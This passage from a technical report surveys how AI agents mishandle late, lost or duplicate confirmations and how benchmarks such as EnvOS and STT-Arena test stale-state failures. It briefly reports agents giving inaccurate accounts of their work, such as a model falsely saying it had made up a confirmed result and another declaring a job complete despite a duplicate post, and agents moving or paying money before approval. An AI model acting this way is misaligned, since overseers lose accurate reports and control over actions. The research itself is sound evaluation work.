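- It tries to close the filing, and the system rejects the call.

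The agent had made 21 queries by then, but the evaluator found that none established the legal rule required to close the filing. The agent had correctly passed on the results of the two previous steps, so it had the receipts for its own work but not the outside evidence. The rejection kept the filing open.

Agents usually do better when they are given the evidence than when they have to find it. On 100 of the single-action cases, Lin and colleagues gave three pairings all the facts and a valid proposed action. The agents correctly approved the action in 95% to 99% of cases, but completed only 28% to 52% of the same cases by themselves. Part of that gap arose because agents working by themselves also had to construct the action. In a later control that supplied the proposed action in both conditions, seven pairings did 5 to 22 percentage points better when they were also given the facts,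 and an eighth did worse.

In these runs, the agent could obtain every record it asked for. A separate experiment on 43 single-action cases made one decisive record unavailable. Without it, the three pairings tested acted 37 to 45 percentage points less often, but still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where the agent acted, it had called the tool that normally returns the missing record, though it may have asked for something else. A warning that missing evidence does not imply safety made no clear difference.

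Agents acted less often when the requester falsely said that somebody had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. With this assurance, they acted in only 6, 10 and 6 of the 43 cases. The claim may have drawn their attention to the missing record, but the experiment cannot show why they held back. The record never arrived in these runs, so the results are only an approximate guide to what agents do when a receipt is on its way.

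### Repeating an action that already worked

A missing confirmation can also lead an agent to repeat an action. The usual cause is a timeout, where the software stops waiting for a reply. Consider a payment of $200 to Alex:

1. The agent sends the payment request.
2. The server pays Alex.
3. The server replies that it has paid, and the network drops the reply.
4. After 30 seconds, the agent's software reports a timeout.

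If the network drops the request instead, the server never pays Alex, but the agent receives the same timeout after 30 seconds, so it cannot tell the two cases apart. *RetryBench* (2026), a benchmark built around the decision whether to resend the payment, adds a third case, in which the server is still working on the request. Resending completes the task if the network dropped the first request, but pays Alex twice in the other two cases.

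An error message can be just as ambiguous. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a task in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. The payment to Alex went through, but the server returned a general error. In one run the agent checked its payments to Alex before continuing, but in another it started again from Alex without checking and paid Alex twice. The extra $200 emptied the user's Venmo balance, and the agent paid the last coworker with the user's card. The task's evaluator missed the duplicate because it checked only who had received money and whether each payment was $200.

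*Exploring the Hidden Cost* compares three responses to the error and concludes that checking first is the only one that is correct whether or not the payment went through. The first two rows below show that comparison, and the last row adds the slow request described in *RetryBench*.

| What happened to the first request | Resend immediately | Stop and report | Look, then resend if nothing is there |
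|---|---|---|---|
| It failed | One payment | No payment | One payment |
| It went through | Two payments | One payment | One payment |
| It goes through after the agent looks | Two payments | One payment | Two payments |

The last row is more than a theoretical possibility. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), a study of duplicate actions by agents, recorded it when Claude Opus 5.5 announced a software release on LinkedIn:

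- The agent publishes the announcement, and the call times out.
- It lists the account's recent posts and finds no announcement.
- It publishes again, and the call succeeds.
- The delayed first request also goes through, so the announcement appears twice.

The agent then reported the job complete. It had checked carefully, and its list of posts was accurate when it read them, but the list then went out of date, causing a stale-state failure. An authoritative check would have had to show both that no post existed and that the first request could not commit later, for example through confirmation that the server had cancelled that request.

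An agent can also repeat an action after receiving confirmation. In a run from *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 processed a $15.50 purchase that earned the customer 155 loyalty points, and the tools confirmed it. When the simulated user pressed for timestamps and identifiers the tools had not returned, the agent claimed it had made up the result. The run also contained a second checkout, which left the balance at 310 points. The checks on the agent's actions, their order and its answer passed, but the check on the final balance failed.

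Some actions are safe to repeat without precautions. Setting an alarm's snooze to ten minutes a second time changes nothing, because the new setting is identical to the one it replaces. But a second payment is added to the first, so the server needs a way to recognize the repeat.

### How an idempotency key makes a retry safe

An idempotency key gives the server that information. The agent's software attaches the key to the request, and the server stores the result under it. If a request with the same key arrives again, the server returns the stored result without running the action a second time. The protection depends on reusing the key, as a charge of $80 shows:

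| Time | Retry with the same key | Retry with a fresh key |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent sends the charge with key A | The agent sends the charge with key A |
| 10:00:01 | The server charges $80, and the network drops the reply | The server charges $80, and the network drops the reply |
| 10:00:31 | The agent's software reports a timeout | The agent's software reports a timeout |
| 10:00:32 | The agent resends the charge with key A | The agent resends the charge with key B |
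| 10:00:33 | The server finds key A and returns the first result | The server finds no key B and charges another $80 |
| Total charged | $80 | $160 |

An agent that retries with the same key does not need to know whether the first attempt worked. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Claude Opus 5.5 published an announcement on Mastodon with a key made from the release's version number and the platform's name. The call timed out after the post had gone up. The agent published again without checking whether the post was there, and only one post appeared.

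A fresh key can result from an ordinary programming choice. Mansoor and colleagues compute the key as a hash, a short code that changes if any of its inputs change:

key = hash(agent, type of action, content of the request, time bucket)

Suppose each time bucket covers five minutes. A first attempt at 10:04:50 and a retry at 10:05:20 fall into different buckets, so software that recomputes the key for the retry will produce a new one. The key could also change with the content, because a language model may word the payment note slightly differently the second time. The software should compute the key once, store it with the intended payment and send it with every attempt, as the protocol specifies.

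*Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a proposed design for the tools that companies give to agents, computes the key from only some of the request's fields. A designer can leave out the payment note so that rewording it doesn't change the key. But if the designer leaves out too much, and the key contains only the customer and the amount, two genuine charges of $80 on the same day will share a key, and the server will treat the second as a repeat. The server stores each key for only 24 hours by default, so if an agent retries after two days, the server may charge the customer again even though the key is correct.

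If a server doesn't support keys, the software can check for an existing result before each retry, but Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves a small window for duplicates.

### Ignoring a receipt that overturns earlier work

A receipt that arrives late may show that the agent has to undo something. Suppose a customer pays off a loan by check:

- Monday: The agent records the check and prepares to release the bank's claim on the customer's truck.
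- Wednesday: A notice arrives that the check has bounced.
- Thursday: The release goes out as prepared, and the bank no longer has security for a loan that the customer still owes.

The agent acted correctly on Monday given what it knew. The error was leaving the release in place on Wednesday. If the agent's run had ended by then, the notice would have gone unread unless other software restarted the agent or alerted a person.

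In one *Bank-World* task that follows this pattern, the agent must withdraw release work after a returned check and revise the amount due. Only 5 of 32 attempts passed in full. In the one failed attempt with a published explanation, the agent got the interest calculation wrong, so the score does not measure how often agents ignored the returned check. Agents did much better on a task that required withdrawing an outdated review request, with 26 of 32 attempts passing in full.

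Agents can also read the overturning record and fail to use it. In a task about a company's cash reserves, GPT-6.1 Sol read transactions showing that a payroll payment had been returned. It still based the reserve on that payroll, although the customer's mandate required the most recent completed one, so its two loan payments were $3,752.17 too large in total. Waiting longer would not have helped, because the return was already on record when the agent looked.

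When a fact is corrected, an agent has to update everything that depends on it. In another task, an amendment arrived partway through all 32 attempts, and the agents updated all the required records and instructions in 27 of them. Sol did so in only 4 of its 8 attempts. In a separate task on late charges, Grok correctly reported that the manager had approved a waiver of $138.40, but left instructions that still permitted a waiver of $250. A colleague following those instructions later could have waived $111.60 too much.

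### Treating an old or duplicate receipt as new

Messaging systems often deliver the same message twice, because the sender also resends when it gets no reply. The second copy can pass for a receipt for something else:

- 10:00: The agent refunds order A, for $80.
- 10:01: The confirmation for order A arrives.
- 10:05: The agent requests a refund of order B, also for $80, and the request fails.
- 10:06: A second copy of the confirmation for order A arrives.
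- 10:07: The agent tells the customer of order B that the money is on its way.

The agent matched the receipt by amount and time. A unique refund ID would have shown that the receipt belonged to order A.

Sharma (2026), in *When Is a Reconciliation Break Real?*, tested two ways of matching records in a simulation of reconciliation, the process of comparing the payments a business expects with those its bank reports. A program that matched records by amount and date paired the wrong ones in 24.0% of its verdicts when messages arrived normally, and in 36.4% when the simulation added duplicates. A program that matched by identifier dropped the duplicates and made no wrong matches in either condition. The simulation used only eight different amounts, so coincidental matches were more common than they would be with more varied prices.

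Approvals need the same treatment, because an approval for one payment can look like permission for a similar one. In five attempts at a *Bank-World* task about a truck sale, Sol had approval to pay exactly $33,973.81 but paid $33,953.34. The lower figure was the correct payoff, but Sol had not got new approval for it. The benchmark's audit compares the amount, the target and the order of events, and never counts one approval for two actions.

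### Citing a later receipt for an earlier decision

The same task shows how a later message can seem to justify an earlier choice. After the truck sale, $10,105.91 remained. The customer wanted some of it for payroll and the rest applied to a credit line, but had not said how much to keep. One of Grok's attempts went like this:

- The agent puts the entire $10,105.91 into the customer's operating account.
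- It then acknowledges that nothing in the file gives the payroll amount, and offers to change the split later.
- The manager sees the posting and tells the agent to leave it.

The manager accepted the allocation only after the agent had moved the money, and he had not checked with the customer. A later account that said only that he had accepted it would be true but would omit both facts. *Bank-World* treats his reply as a flaw in the simulation. In another attempt, the agent asked before moving the money and learned that the customer wanted $6,000 for payroll. That left $4,105.91 for the credit line, which the first allocation had not paid down.

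A lucky guess does not satisfy the task either. *Bank-World* constructed a run in which the agent guessed the correct $6,000 before the customer's instruction arrived. The run passed the automatic balance checks but failed the requirement to have the instruction before posting.

In the roof-repair attempt, the final file contains a $51,800 transfer and an approval for the same amount. Someone summarizing the file could write that the agent transferred the money with the manager's approval, and a reader would find documents for both. Only the times show that the approval came 3 minutes and 11 seconds after the transfer. The late approval still gives the bank a reason not to reverse the transfer.

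### Declaring a payment missing too soon

An agent can also give up on a receipt too early. It might report a payment as missing, chase a customer who has already paid, or charge the customer again. Sharma gives a rule for the earliest moment at which a program may declare an expected payment missing:

D = e + W + L

Here e is when the money moved according to the business's ledger, W is any further time in which the matching bank movement may occur, and L is the bank's declared maximum delay in publishing that movement. Before D, the missing record could still arrive on time, so its absence proves nothing.

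Times in the worked example are minutes of a simulated day. A card payment settles at minute 1000. The bank publishes its records in hourly batches, and each record appears at least 15 minutes after the money moves. The record of this payment can therefore appear from minute 1015 to minute 1074, depending on when in the hourly cycle the payment settled. With L = 75 and W = 0, D is minute 1075.

A program that declares the payment missing at minute 1060 breaks the rule even if the record never arrives, because it could still have arrived at minute 1070. Like the guessed $6,000, the program's conclusion can turn out to be correct even though it was unjustified.

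A fixed timeout often measures the wrong interval, because it starts when the program learns of the payment. Sharma compares a ledger that reports promptly with one that reports late:

| The ledger reports the payment at | An 80-minute timeout ends at | The rule allows a verdict from |
|---|---|---|
| Minute 1002 | Minute 1082 | Minute 1075 |
| Minute 1200 | Minute 1280 | Minute 1075 |

The bank behaves the same way in both rows, but the verdicts come 198 minutes apart. Counting from the time of the payment itself removes this difference and keeps a late ledger report from making a missing payment harder to notice.

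Premature verdicts can also come from a common fix for stalled programs. A program that combines several streams of records may stall while one source is silent, so engineers configure it to ignore any source that has been silent for a set time. But a bank that publishes every hour is normally silent for most of the hour. In Sharma's simulation, ignoring the bank after 5 minutes of silence led to unjustified verdicts on 5.42% of expected payments, even though no source was late. The rate fell to 0.45% with a 30-minute limit and to zero with a 60-minute limit, which matches the bank's publishing cycle.

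The rule is reliable only if delays stay within the declared maximum. When the simulation made both sources late, the slowest bank record took 326 minutes against a declared maximum of 75. Four programs that matched payments by identifier then reported as missing between 18.3% and 23.0% of the payments that the bank had settled. At most 1.01% of their verdicts broke the rule, so nearly all of these errors came from delays that exceeded the declared limits. The test used synthetic payments and conventional programs with no language models, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents make this mistake. The rule also doesn't apply directly to a manager's approval, unless the manager has promised to answer by a certain time.

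Charging the customer again can be unsafe even when the verdict is justified. If the bank is later than it promised, an agent that resubmits the payment at minute 1075 with a new idempotency key may find both charges in the bank's records at minute 1200. If the agent reused the original key and the server still had it stored, the server would return the first result without charging the customer again.

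## How can a test change the state before the agent acts?

A test can pause the agent after it reads a fact, change that fact, and let the agent continue. Running the agent many times and waiting for a race to happen by chance works badly when races are rare. If a race occurs in 0.5% of runs and 40% of those runs end badly, the failure rate is 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.002, or 0.2%. The chance that 300 ordinary runs show no failure is then 0.998^300, or about 55%.

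A team would need about 1,500 ordinary runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. If the test creates the race in every run and 40% of runs still end badly, six runs are enough, because 1 − 0.6^6 is about 95%. In a private test copy of a system, the agent is often the only user. Nothing then changes between its read and its write, so ordinary runs will never produce the failure.

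A forced test measures how often an agent fails when the state changes before it acts. To estimate how often the failure will occur in use, the team has to multiply that rate by the frequency of real races, which it may be able to estimate from logs of past changes. The forced rate and the rate in use can differ widely. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, a program that checked a record and then wrote to it without a guard made unsafe writes in 45.5% of forced trials, but in at most 0.2% of attempts when changes arrived at random times.

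### Pausing between the read and the write

This method is barrier injection. It has six steps:

1. Run the agent once without interference and save every tool call.
2. List each read and the later write that depends on it.
3. Restore the starting state and run the agent again.
4. Pause the run when the result of the chosen read has reached the model.
5. Make one change.
6. Resume the run and, when it ends, inspect the final state and the log.

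In pseudocode:

```
for each (read, write) in dependent_pairs:
    for change in [none, harmless, invalidating]:
        restore(starting_state)
        run the agent until the model has the result of read
        if the agent stopped before that:
            record "not triggered" and go to the next case
        pause the agent
        apply(change)        # once only
        resume the agent until it stops
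        record check(final_state, log)
```

For the refund agent, the chosen read is the order's status and the write is the refund. The three cases have these correct results:

| Change during the pause | Correct result | What another result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent refunds $80 | The agent cannot do the task, or the test is broken |
| A colleague adds a note to the order | The agent refunds $80 | The agent or a safeguard stopped safe work |
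| A colleague refunds the order | The agent issues no refund | The agent acted on stale state |

An agent that never does anything gets the last row right, so it would pass a test that left out the other two rows. The shop pays out exactly $80 in all three correct runs, so checking only the total doesn't show whether the agent or the colleague paid it.

When the test pauses the workflow determines what it examines. If the colleague's refund happens just after the agent reads the status, the agent can still check again before it acts. If the test software instead holds the agent's refund request and makes the change then, the agent can no longer notice it, and only a commit guard, a check the system makes when the action takes effect, can stop the second refund. Both tests are useful, but a team that combines their results won't know whether the agent or the guard needs work.

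Pausing the agent can also deadlock the test. If the agent's software holds a lock on the record, the test's writer waits for the agent to release it while the agent waits for the test to resume. Zheng and colleagues have their writer stop waiting after 250 milliseconds, make its change after the agent commits, and record that the change missed the gap. Such a trial shows that the lock kept the change out, but not how the agent would have handled it.

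### Finding where to pause

*Mind the Gap* uses its benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, to show how common the gaps are. The benchmark's 66 tasks come from AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work, each with a reference list of correct tool calls. The researchers started with 97 tasks and removed those about prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent) and those with fewer than two tool calls, since a single call leaves no gap between a check and a use.

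They then checked each reference list by hand for a call that reads something and a later call that assumes it has not changed. They found such a pair in 56 of the 66 tasks, or 85%. They did not change anything between the two calls, so the 56 are places where a failure could occur. A tester would still have to force a change in each one to learn what the agent does.

Automating the search worked poorly. The researchers had GPT-4o use the tool descriptions to mark every ordered pair of tools that could form a risky check and use. A monitor that looked for those pairs detected 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences and only 14% of the vulnerable sequences that the agent planned. The descriptions cover what a tool does but not what the user wants or what the agent intends, and the researchers had used both when labelling by hand. A team making its own list should therefore work from logs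 of real runs and consider the task in each one.

*Mind the Gap* also tested three defences, all with GPT-4o as the agent's model. The first rewrote the user's request to discourage risky sequences, which reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. The second was the monitor described above. The third combined risky pairs of calls into single tools, which shortened the average gap in the Slack tasks from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. Most of that reduction came from removing the model's turn between the two calls, so this defence suits only pairs that need no judgement in between.

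With all three defences, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five. It is unclear why the starting figure is so low, since the researchers had labelled 55 of 66 plans as vulnerable. The figure may include only the vulnerabilities that the monitor detected, as 14% of 55 is about eight. If so, the improvement was measured with a monitor that misses most vulnerabilities.

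### Starting the run with outdated records

The easiest change to arrange is one that happens before the agent starts. *ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) has 362 tasks built from 17 scenarios in which the agent finds partial, outdated or conflicting records. The agent types commands to work with task lists, calendars, email and files, and has 25 steps. A generator fills in a template with details such as a city or a date and produces the instruction, the starting records, a correct series of commands and the checks together, so changing the city also changes the checks.

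In one task, the user reports that something in the setup for a Seattle release is wrong. The task list contains an outdated follow-up item. The agent has to retire that item, create the correct one, and add a matching calendar event. An agent that adds the new item but leaves the old one fails the test.

The best of seven models, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 45.3% of the tasks in full, and the weakest, Kimi-K2.5, completed 35.9%. All seven scored at least 95% on avoiding duplicates, but none got above about 17% on replacing a wrong item. Scores on resuming an interrupted workflow ranged from 17% to 90%. Lai and colleagues attribute that spread largely to whether an agent looked at the existing records before acting.

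Nothing changes on its own while these agents work. An agent that reads every record only once, at the start, could get a perfect score and would still issue the double refund.

### Changing a value the agent has already seen

A test of the check-use gap itself has to change the state after the agent reads it. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) does this in two simulated workplace applications. In one, the agent books a clinic appointment. It first opens a page that shows where a session takes place. When it next makes an eligible request to the booking form, the application moves the session without announcing the change. The test logs separately that the server sent the old page and that the model received it, because a page can get lost on the way.

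Before using a model, the researchers ran scripts through each case. They checked that the change happened once, after the read, and only to the intended record. A correct script had to finish the task, and a deliberately careless one had to fail. They also edited saved logs to test whether the checker would detect the edits.

In the other application, the agent approves an insurance claim, and the policy's limit changes after the agent has read it. The correct amount is:

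approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit)

Suppose a customer claims $1,200 on a policy with a $200 deductible and a $1,500 limit. The correct approval is $1,000. If the limit falls to $800, the correct approval becomes $800, so the change is invalidating. If the limit falls only to $1,300, the correct approval is still $1,000, so the change is harmless even though it affects the same field. A tester can use such pairs to find out whether an agent works out what a change means or stops whenever it sees one. Kadu and colleagues used a change to an unrelated policy as their harmless case.

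The session or limit changed in every run of the main comparison. The conditions differed in what the agent saw just before its final step:

| Shown before the final step | Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 of 16 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| A reminder to check, with a link | 2 of 16 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
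| The current value | 15 of 16 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

In the clinic task, only one of the 16 runs with a reminder followed the link. The advantage of showing the current location over a reminder stayed statistically significant after correction for all the tests in the paper. Sonnet's gain in the insurance task was significant only before that correction, and Gemini's was not significant even then.

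Opus 5 failed every clinic task without help but passed every insurance task, looking up the policy again after the change in all ten insurance runs. The wording of the instructions may explain some of the difference, because the insurance instructions refer to the policy in force at the time of approval and the clinic instructions contain no similar hint. A test of one task is therefore weak evidence of whether a model generally rechecks.

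The clinic task had few controls. The researchers ran only three cases with a harmless change, all with the current location displayed, and Opus 5 passed all three. They did no runs in which the session stayed in place and the agent got no extra information, so it is unclear how many of the 16 failures would have happened even if the session had not moved.

Some runs never reach the change because the agent skips the read that triggers it. Kadu and colleagues counted these runs as failures in the insurance task but replaced them in the clinic task. Either rule can mislead, because counting them makes the failure total include agents that never held a stale value, while replacing them hides agents that act without reading anything. Reporting the number of these runs separately is safer.

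The test software itself can be wrong. The team found 11 defects during development, seven of them after the faulty code had already been used to score runs. In a later check, a separate AI agent produced 39 run logs with deliberate errors. The software caught 25 and accepted 12 as clean, although the researchers dispute some of the expected verdicts.

### Letting the clock run

A test can also use a simulated clock to set when the state changes. In *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), the agent uses a simulated phone with twelve apps, and time passes while the model generates its answer. Messages arrive and appointments change whether or not the agent is ready. In one task, the agent has to message several colleagues about who will order a cab, then order it if nobody has replied after three minutes.

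The benchmark has 1,120 scenarios. People wrote 800 of them, and the other 320 are variants that add noise or replace the apps with other agents. GPT-5 with high reasoning had the best overall score, 42.1%, but scored 0.0% on the tasks with tight timing. When the researchers stopped counting generation time, its score on those tasks rose to 34.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Slow answers therefore caused many of the failures. These models are from 2025, and current ones may be faster or slower.

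An outage at the model provider would also use up time and make the agent look slow. Froger and colleagues avoid this by pausing the clock during each model call, then advancing it by a simulated generation time.

A running clock is realistic, but it doesn't guarantee that a change falls between a read and a write. If a friend changes a meeting at 10:02:00, an agent that reads the calendar at 10:01:50 and acts at 10:01:58 finishes before the change. An agent that reads at 10:02:10 gets the new time. Neither run tests stale state, so the log has to record how often the change came between the read and the write. The phone also notifies the agent of important events, which makes many of its changes easier to catch than the clinic's silent one.

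### Changes that force a new plan

If a change breaks the original plan, the agent has to do more than notice it. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 227 tasks built around this problem. Each task has a trigger that changes the state or removes a tool when a specified condition becomes true. The tasks cover nine kinds of conflict, such as an expired booking window, a vehicle that has moved to another depot or a closed route. In 30 tasks, no solution remains, and the agent has to recognize this and tell the user.

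In one example, the agent is sending insulin to a clinic. After the vehicle leaves, the clinic shortens its opening hours. The agent must cancel the delivery, choose a faster vehicle and plan a direct route.

To check each case, one agent writes a plan that assumes no conflict, and another carries it out. The case qualifies only if the trigger occurs as designed, has the intended effect, and prevents the plan from succeeding. People then review the case. Despite these checks, the published insulin example contains an inconsistency. The goal is to arrive before 8:00, but the checklist allows arrival until 10:00.

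Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing 35.4% of the tasks overall, 41.8% of the easy ones and 23.7% of the hard ones. Hui and colleagues also tested four models on a version without triggers. All four did better, and their ranking changed, so a model's score on the static version was a poor guide to how well it would handle disruption. They describe acting on outdated state as a dominant type of failure, but don't report how often it occurred.

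Every trigger has to break the original plan, so the benchmark contains no harmless changes. It therefore can't show whether an agent abandons plans that still work whenever something changes.

The four designs are best suited to different questions:

| Design | When the state changes | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | Before the run | Does the agent inspect and repair existing records? |
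| Kadu and colleagues | After the agent has received the old value | Does the agent recheck before it acts? |
| Froger and colleagues | When the clock reaches the event | Is the agent quick enough, and does it respond to news? |
| Hui and colleagues | When a chosen condition becomes true | Can the agent find another way to finish? |

### Finding the worst moment

Testers of ordinary software have long faced the same problem with threads, the parts of a program that run at the same time. A bug may appear only if the computer switches between threads at one particular point. The usual remedy was to run the program under heavy load for a long time. Musuvathi, Qadeer and Ball (2007) criticized this approach in *CHESS* because it covers too few cases and gives unpredictable results.

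*Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs*, by Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues, describes CHESS, a tool that controls when a program switches between threads. CHESS systematically runs the program through possible orders of events. When one order causes an error, CHESS can repeat it so that a programmer can study it. MIT's *L16* lecture notes mention a test that had passed for many months before it failed, and CHESS found the bug in 20 seconds.

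The number of possible orders grows quickly. If an agent makes 20 tool calls and a colleague makes one change, the change can fall in 21 places. Two agents with 20 calls each can interleave in about 138 billion ways, and testing each order would require a full run with a language model. According to the same lecture notes, a few threads and a few switching points are usually enough to expose a bug, so it makes sense to start with small cases.

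The list of reads and writes narrows the search further. Suppose the agent reads the order's status at call 6 and refunds at call 9, with the refund taking effect immediately. A change before call 6 will show up in the reading, and one after call 9 comes too late to affect the refund. That leaves the points after calls 6, 7 and 8. If the agent opens the order again at call 7, it will catch a change made after call 6 but miss one made after call 7 or 8. A test that pauses only after the first read would pass this agent, so at least one pause should come between the last read and the write.

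The developers of FoundationDB, a database that runs on many machines, control time as well as order. FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* describes simulating a whole group of machines in a single process that does one thing at a time. Simulated time typically advances about ten times as fast as real time. The simulation takes its random choices from a seed, a starting number that always produces the same series, so the developers can repeat a failed run exactly by using the same seed. They estimate that they have run the equivalent of about a trillion CPU-hours of simulation.

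An agent test can use a controlled clock. By moving it from 10:00 to 15:30, the tester can examine a five-and-a-half-hour delay in seconds, including one that changes the order in which receipts arrive. The tester can also pause one program while the others continue. This is roughly what happened in the AWS outage, when one Enactor stalled between checking a plan and applying it.

A tester who can control time must still choose what to change. Lineage-driven fault injection, a method for testing distributed systems, starts from a run that succeeded and works backwards to the events its success depended on. The tester then picks faults that would break every known route to success. If the system still succeeds, it must have used another route, which the tester adds to the known routes before trying again. The search ends when the system fails or no combination of allowed faults is left to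 try.

Suppose that in one run the refund agent correctly pays $80 once. The result depends on the order's status and the warehouse's confirmation, but not on the product photos the agent also opened, so the tester can leave the photos alone. If the system also checks the status when the refund commits, both the agent's reading and the system's check protect against paying twice. A colleague's refund after the agent's last read makes that reading out of date, but the system's check can still stop the second refund. To get a double refund, the tester would also have to make the system's check read from a lagging copy.

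This method is harder to apply to a language model than to a database because a record of what an agent saw does not show what it relied on, as Lin and colleagues noted about their own logs. A tester can treat everything the agent read as a possible dependency, which produces extra test cases, or judge by hand which facts the correct action requires and risk missing some.

### Repeating a run when the model's answers vary

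A seed can make everything inside the simulation repeatable, but a hosted model usually runs outside it. Even when given the same text, the model may choose a different tool, read the records in a different order or skip a read, so the planned pause may never occur. It helps to tie the pause to an event, such as "the agent has received the status of this order", rather than to the sixth tool call.

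Even a model run on the tester's own computers can give different outputs from the same input. Zheng and colleagues ran four small models twice with the same scenarios and seeds but on different hardware. Each model had to propose an action and give the version number of the record it had read. Llama-3.2-3B proposed the same action in every case but gave the same version number in only 57% of them. For Phi-4-mini, the figures were 96% and 61%. The other two models gave almost identical answers in both runs. So a safeguard that compares version numbers could allow an action on one machine and block it on the other.

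Recording a model's proposals and reusing them prevents variation in its answers from affecting the test. Zheng and colleagues saved 3,456 proposals from three models, each with the action, the record and the expected version. They then applied every proposal under 18 arrangements of safeguards without calling the models again, which produced 62,208 results. Because the proposals were the same each time, any difference between two arrangements comes from the safeguards.

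A recorded proposal is fixed, however. If the colleague refunds the order during the pause, a live agent might check again and stop, but the recording will always continue to the refund. Replay can therefore test what a system does with an action the agent has already chosen, but testing whether the agent rechecks requires live runs.

A tester can combine the two by saving the run at the pause, including the model's context and the system's state, and starting several live continuations from there. For example, a colleague could add a harmless note at the start of 20 continuations and issue the refund at the start of 20 others. The model's answers will still vary, but every continuation starts from the same reading. The tester can then compare how often the agent completes the refund after the note with how often it issues a second refund after the colleague's.

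## How can a test control when receipts arrive?

A test can place a small program, the controller, between the agent and the systems that send it receipts. The controller holds each receipt until a specified condition is met, such as the agent having written its summary, and then releases it. The agent keeps working in the meantime, unlike in a test that pauses the run to change the state.

For the refund agent, the condition could be "the agent has sent the refund". If the agent refunds $80 without the warehouse's record, the controller then releases the record, and the tester can observe what the agent does with it.

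An agent that follows the shop's policy would deadlock this test. It won't refund until the record arrives, and the controller won't release the record until the agent refunds. The controller therefore needs a maximum wait, after which it releases the record anyway. In this test, a release by the maximum wait is a good sign, because it means that the agent waited. The log should show what released each receipt:

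```
when a receipt comes in:
    hold it and log the time
before each call to the model:
    find the first held receipt whose condition is true
        or whose maximum wait is over
    add that receipt, if there is one, to the model's input
    log the time and which of the two released it
```

The time that matters is when the receipt enters the model's input, since a receipt in a queue can't affect a decision.

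The agent must also be able to act while the controller holds the receipt. In a simple loop, the software calls a tool and waits for the reply. Delaying that reply by ten minutes lengthens the run by the same amount, but the agent never has to decide without the receipt unless the software times out. A test of late receipts should therefore have the warehouse tool reply immediately that the record is pending, with the record arriving later as a separate message.

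### Why a condition works better than a fixed delay

Suppose the controller releases the warehouse's record 90 seconds into every run. One agent writes its summary after 40 seconds and has to revise it when the record arrives. A slower agent writes its summary after three minutes, when it already has the record. The slower agent may do better only because its test was easier. If the controller instead releases the record after each agent writes its summary, both agents face the same problem.

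Testers of web pages have had similar trouble with fixed delays. *An empirical study of async wait flakiness in front end testing* examined 62 flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code. Of these, 38 waited for a fixed time and 24 waited for the page to reach some state. Developers usually repaired the fixed-time tests by lengthening the wait, and the others by adding a missing synchronization point. Because every test in the sample was flaky, the counts don't measure how often each method fails, but they show that a test waiting for a badly chosen condition can fail too.

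Fixed pauses are still useful for studying slow components. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can pause a run before an agent sends or processes a message, before a tool finishes, or before the model responds.

A condition must refer to something the test software can observe, such as a new file or a tool call, and not to something like "the agent has made up its mind." The maximum wait can bring back the problem of speed. If it is two minutes, the slower agent will again receive the record before writing its summary. Counting the wait in model calls helps, as does setting it well above the slowest agent's usual time.

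### Six faults to inject

Besides delaying a receipt, the controller can lose it, repeat it or change it. This is how each fault could apply to the refund agent:

| Fault | What the controller does | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Holds the warehouse's record until the agent has drafted its reply to the customer | Tell the customer that the refund is pending |
| Loss | Never releases the record | Query the warehouse, and ask a person if that fails |
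| Duplication | Releases the record again after the refund | Issue no second refund |
| Reordering | Releases the inspection report before the older note that the parcel has arrived | Keep following the inspection report |
| Partial content | Removes the line that lists the returned items | Obtain the missing line before refunding |
| Contradiction | Adds a carrier's record that the parcel is still in transit | Find out which record is right before refunding |

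Partial records are especially easy to miss. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected faults into messages between agents on 100 tasks, with three models and three ways of organizing the agents. Of the 8,335 failed runs with complete detection records, 20.7% failed silently, meaning that the run continued without an immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2% for partial messages, which can still look complete. It was 26.3% for corrupted messages, 10.0% for old messages delivered again, and zero when the evidence for the final decision was lost or missed its deadline, since software can detect the gap left by a missing message.

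In one silent failure, the checking agent accepted the message even though three pieces of evidence were missing. The final answer was correct, but the run failed because the task also required the evidence.

The effect of losing a message depends on when the agent loses it. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 runs of website administration tasks in which agents lost a result while still browsing. In 82 runs, the agents later obtained another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without another table failed. When the agents lost the evidence after browsing ended, none of the matched runs succeeded. A test should therefore drop a receipt both when the agent can fetch it again and when it can't.

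Some test tools inject faults at random. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses a seeded schedule with a set chance of a fault at each eligible step. If that chance is 10%, a task with two eligible steps has a 19% chance of at least one fault, and a task with ten has a 65% chance. Long tasks then look harder partly because they contain more faults. Planning one fault per run avoids this.

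### Counting the possible orders

Suppose that the shop also requires a manager's approval for the $80 refund. There are now three receipts (the approval, the warehouse's record and the payment confirmation) and one decision to refund. Four events can occur in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. The payment confirmation can't precede the decision that leads to the payment, which rules out half of them and leaves 12:

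| Receipts that arrive before the decision | Orders |
|---|---|
| Approval and warehouse's record | 2 |
| Approval only | 2 |
| Warehouse's record only | 2 |
| Neither | 6 |

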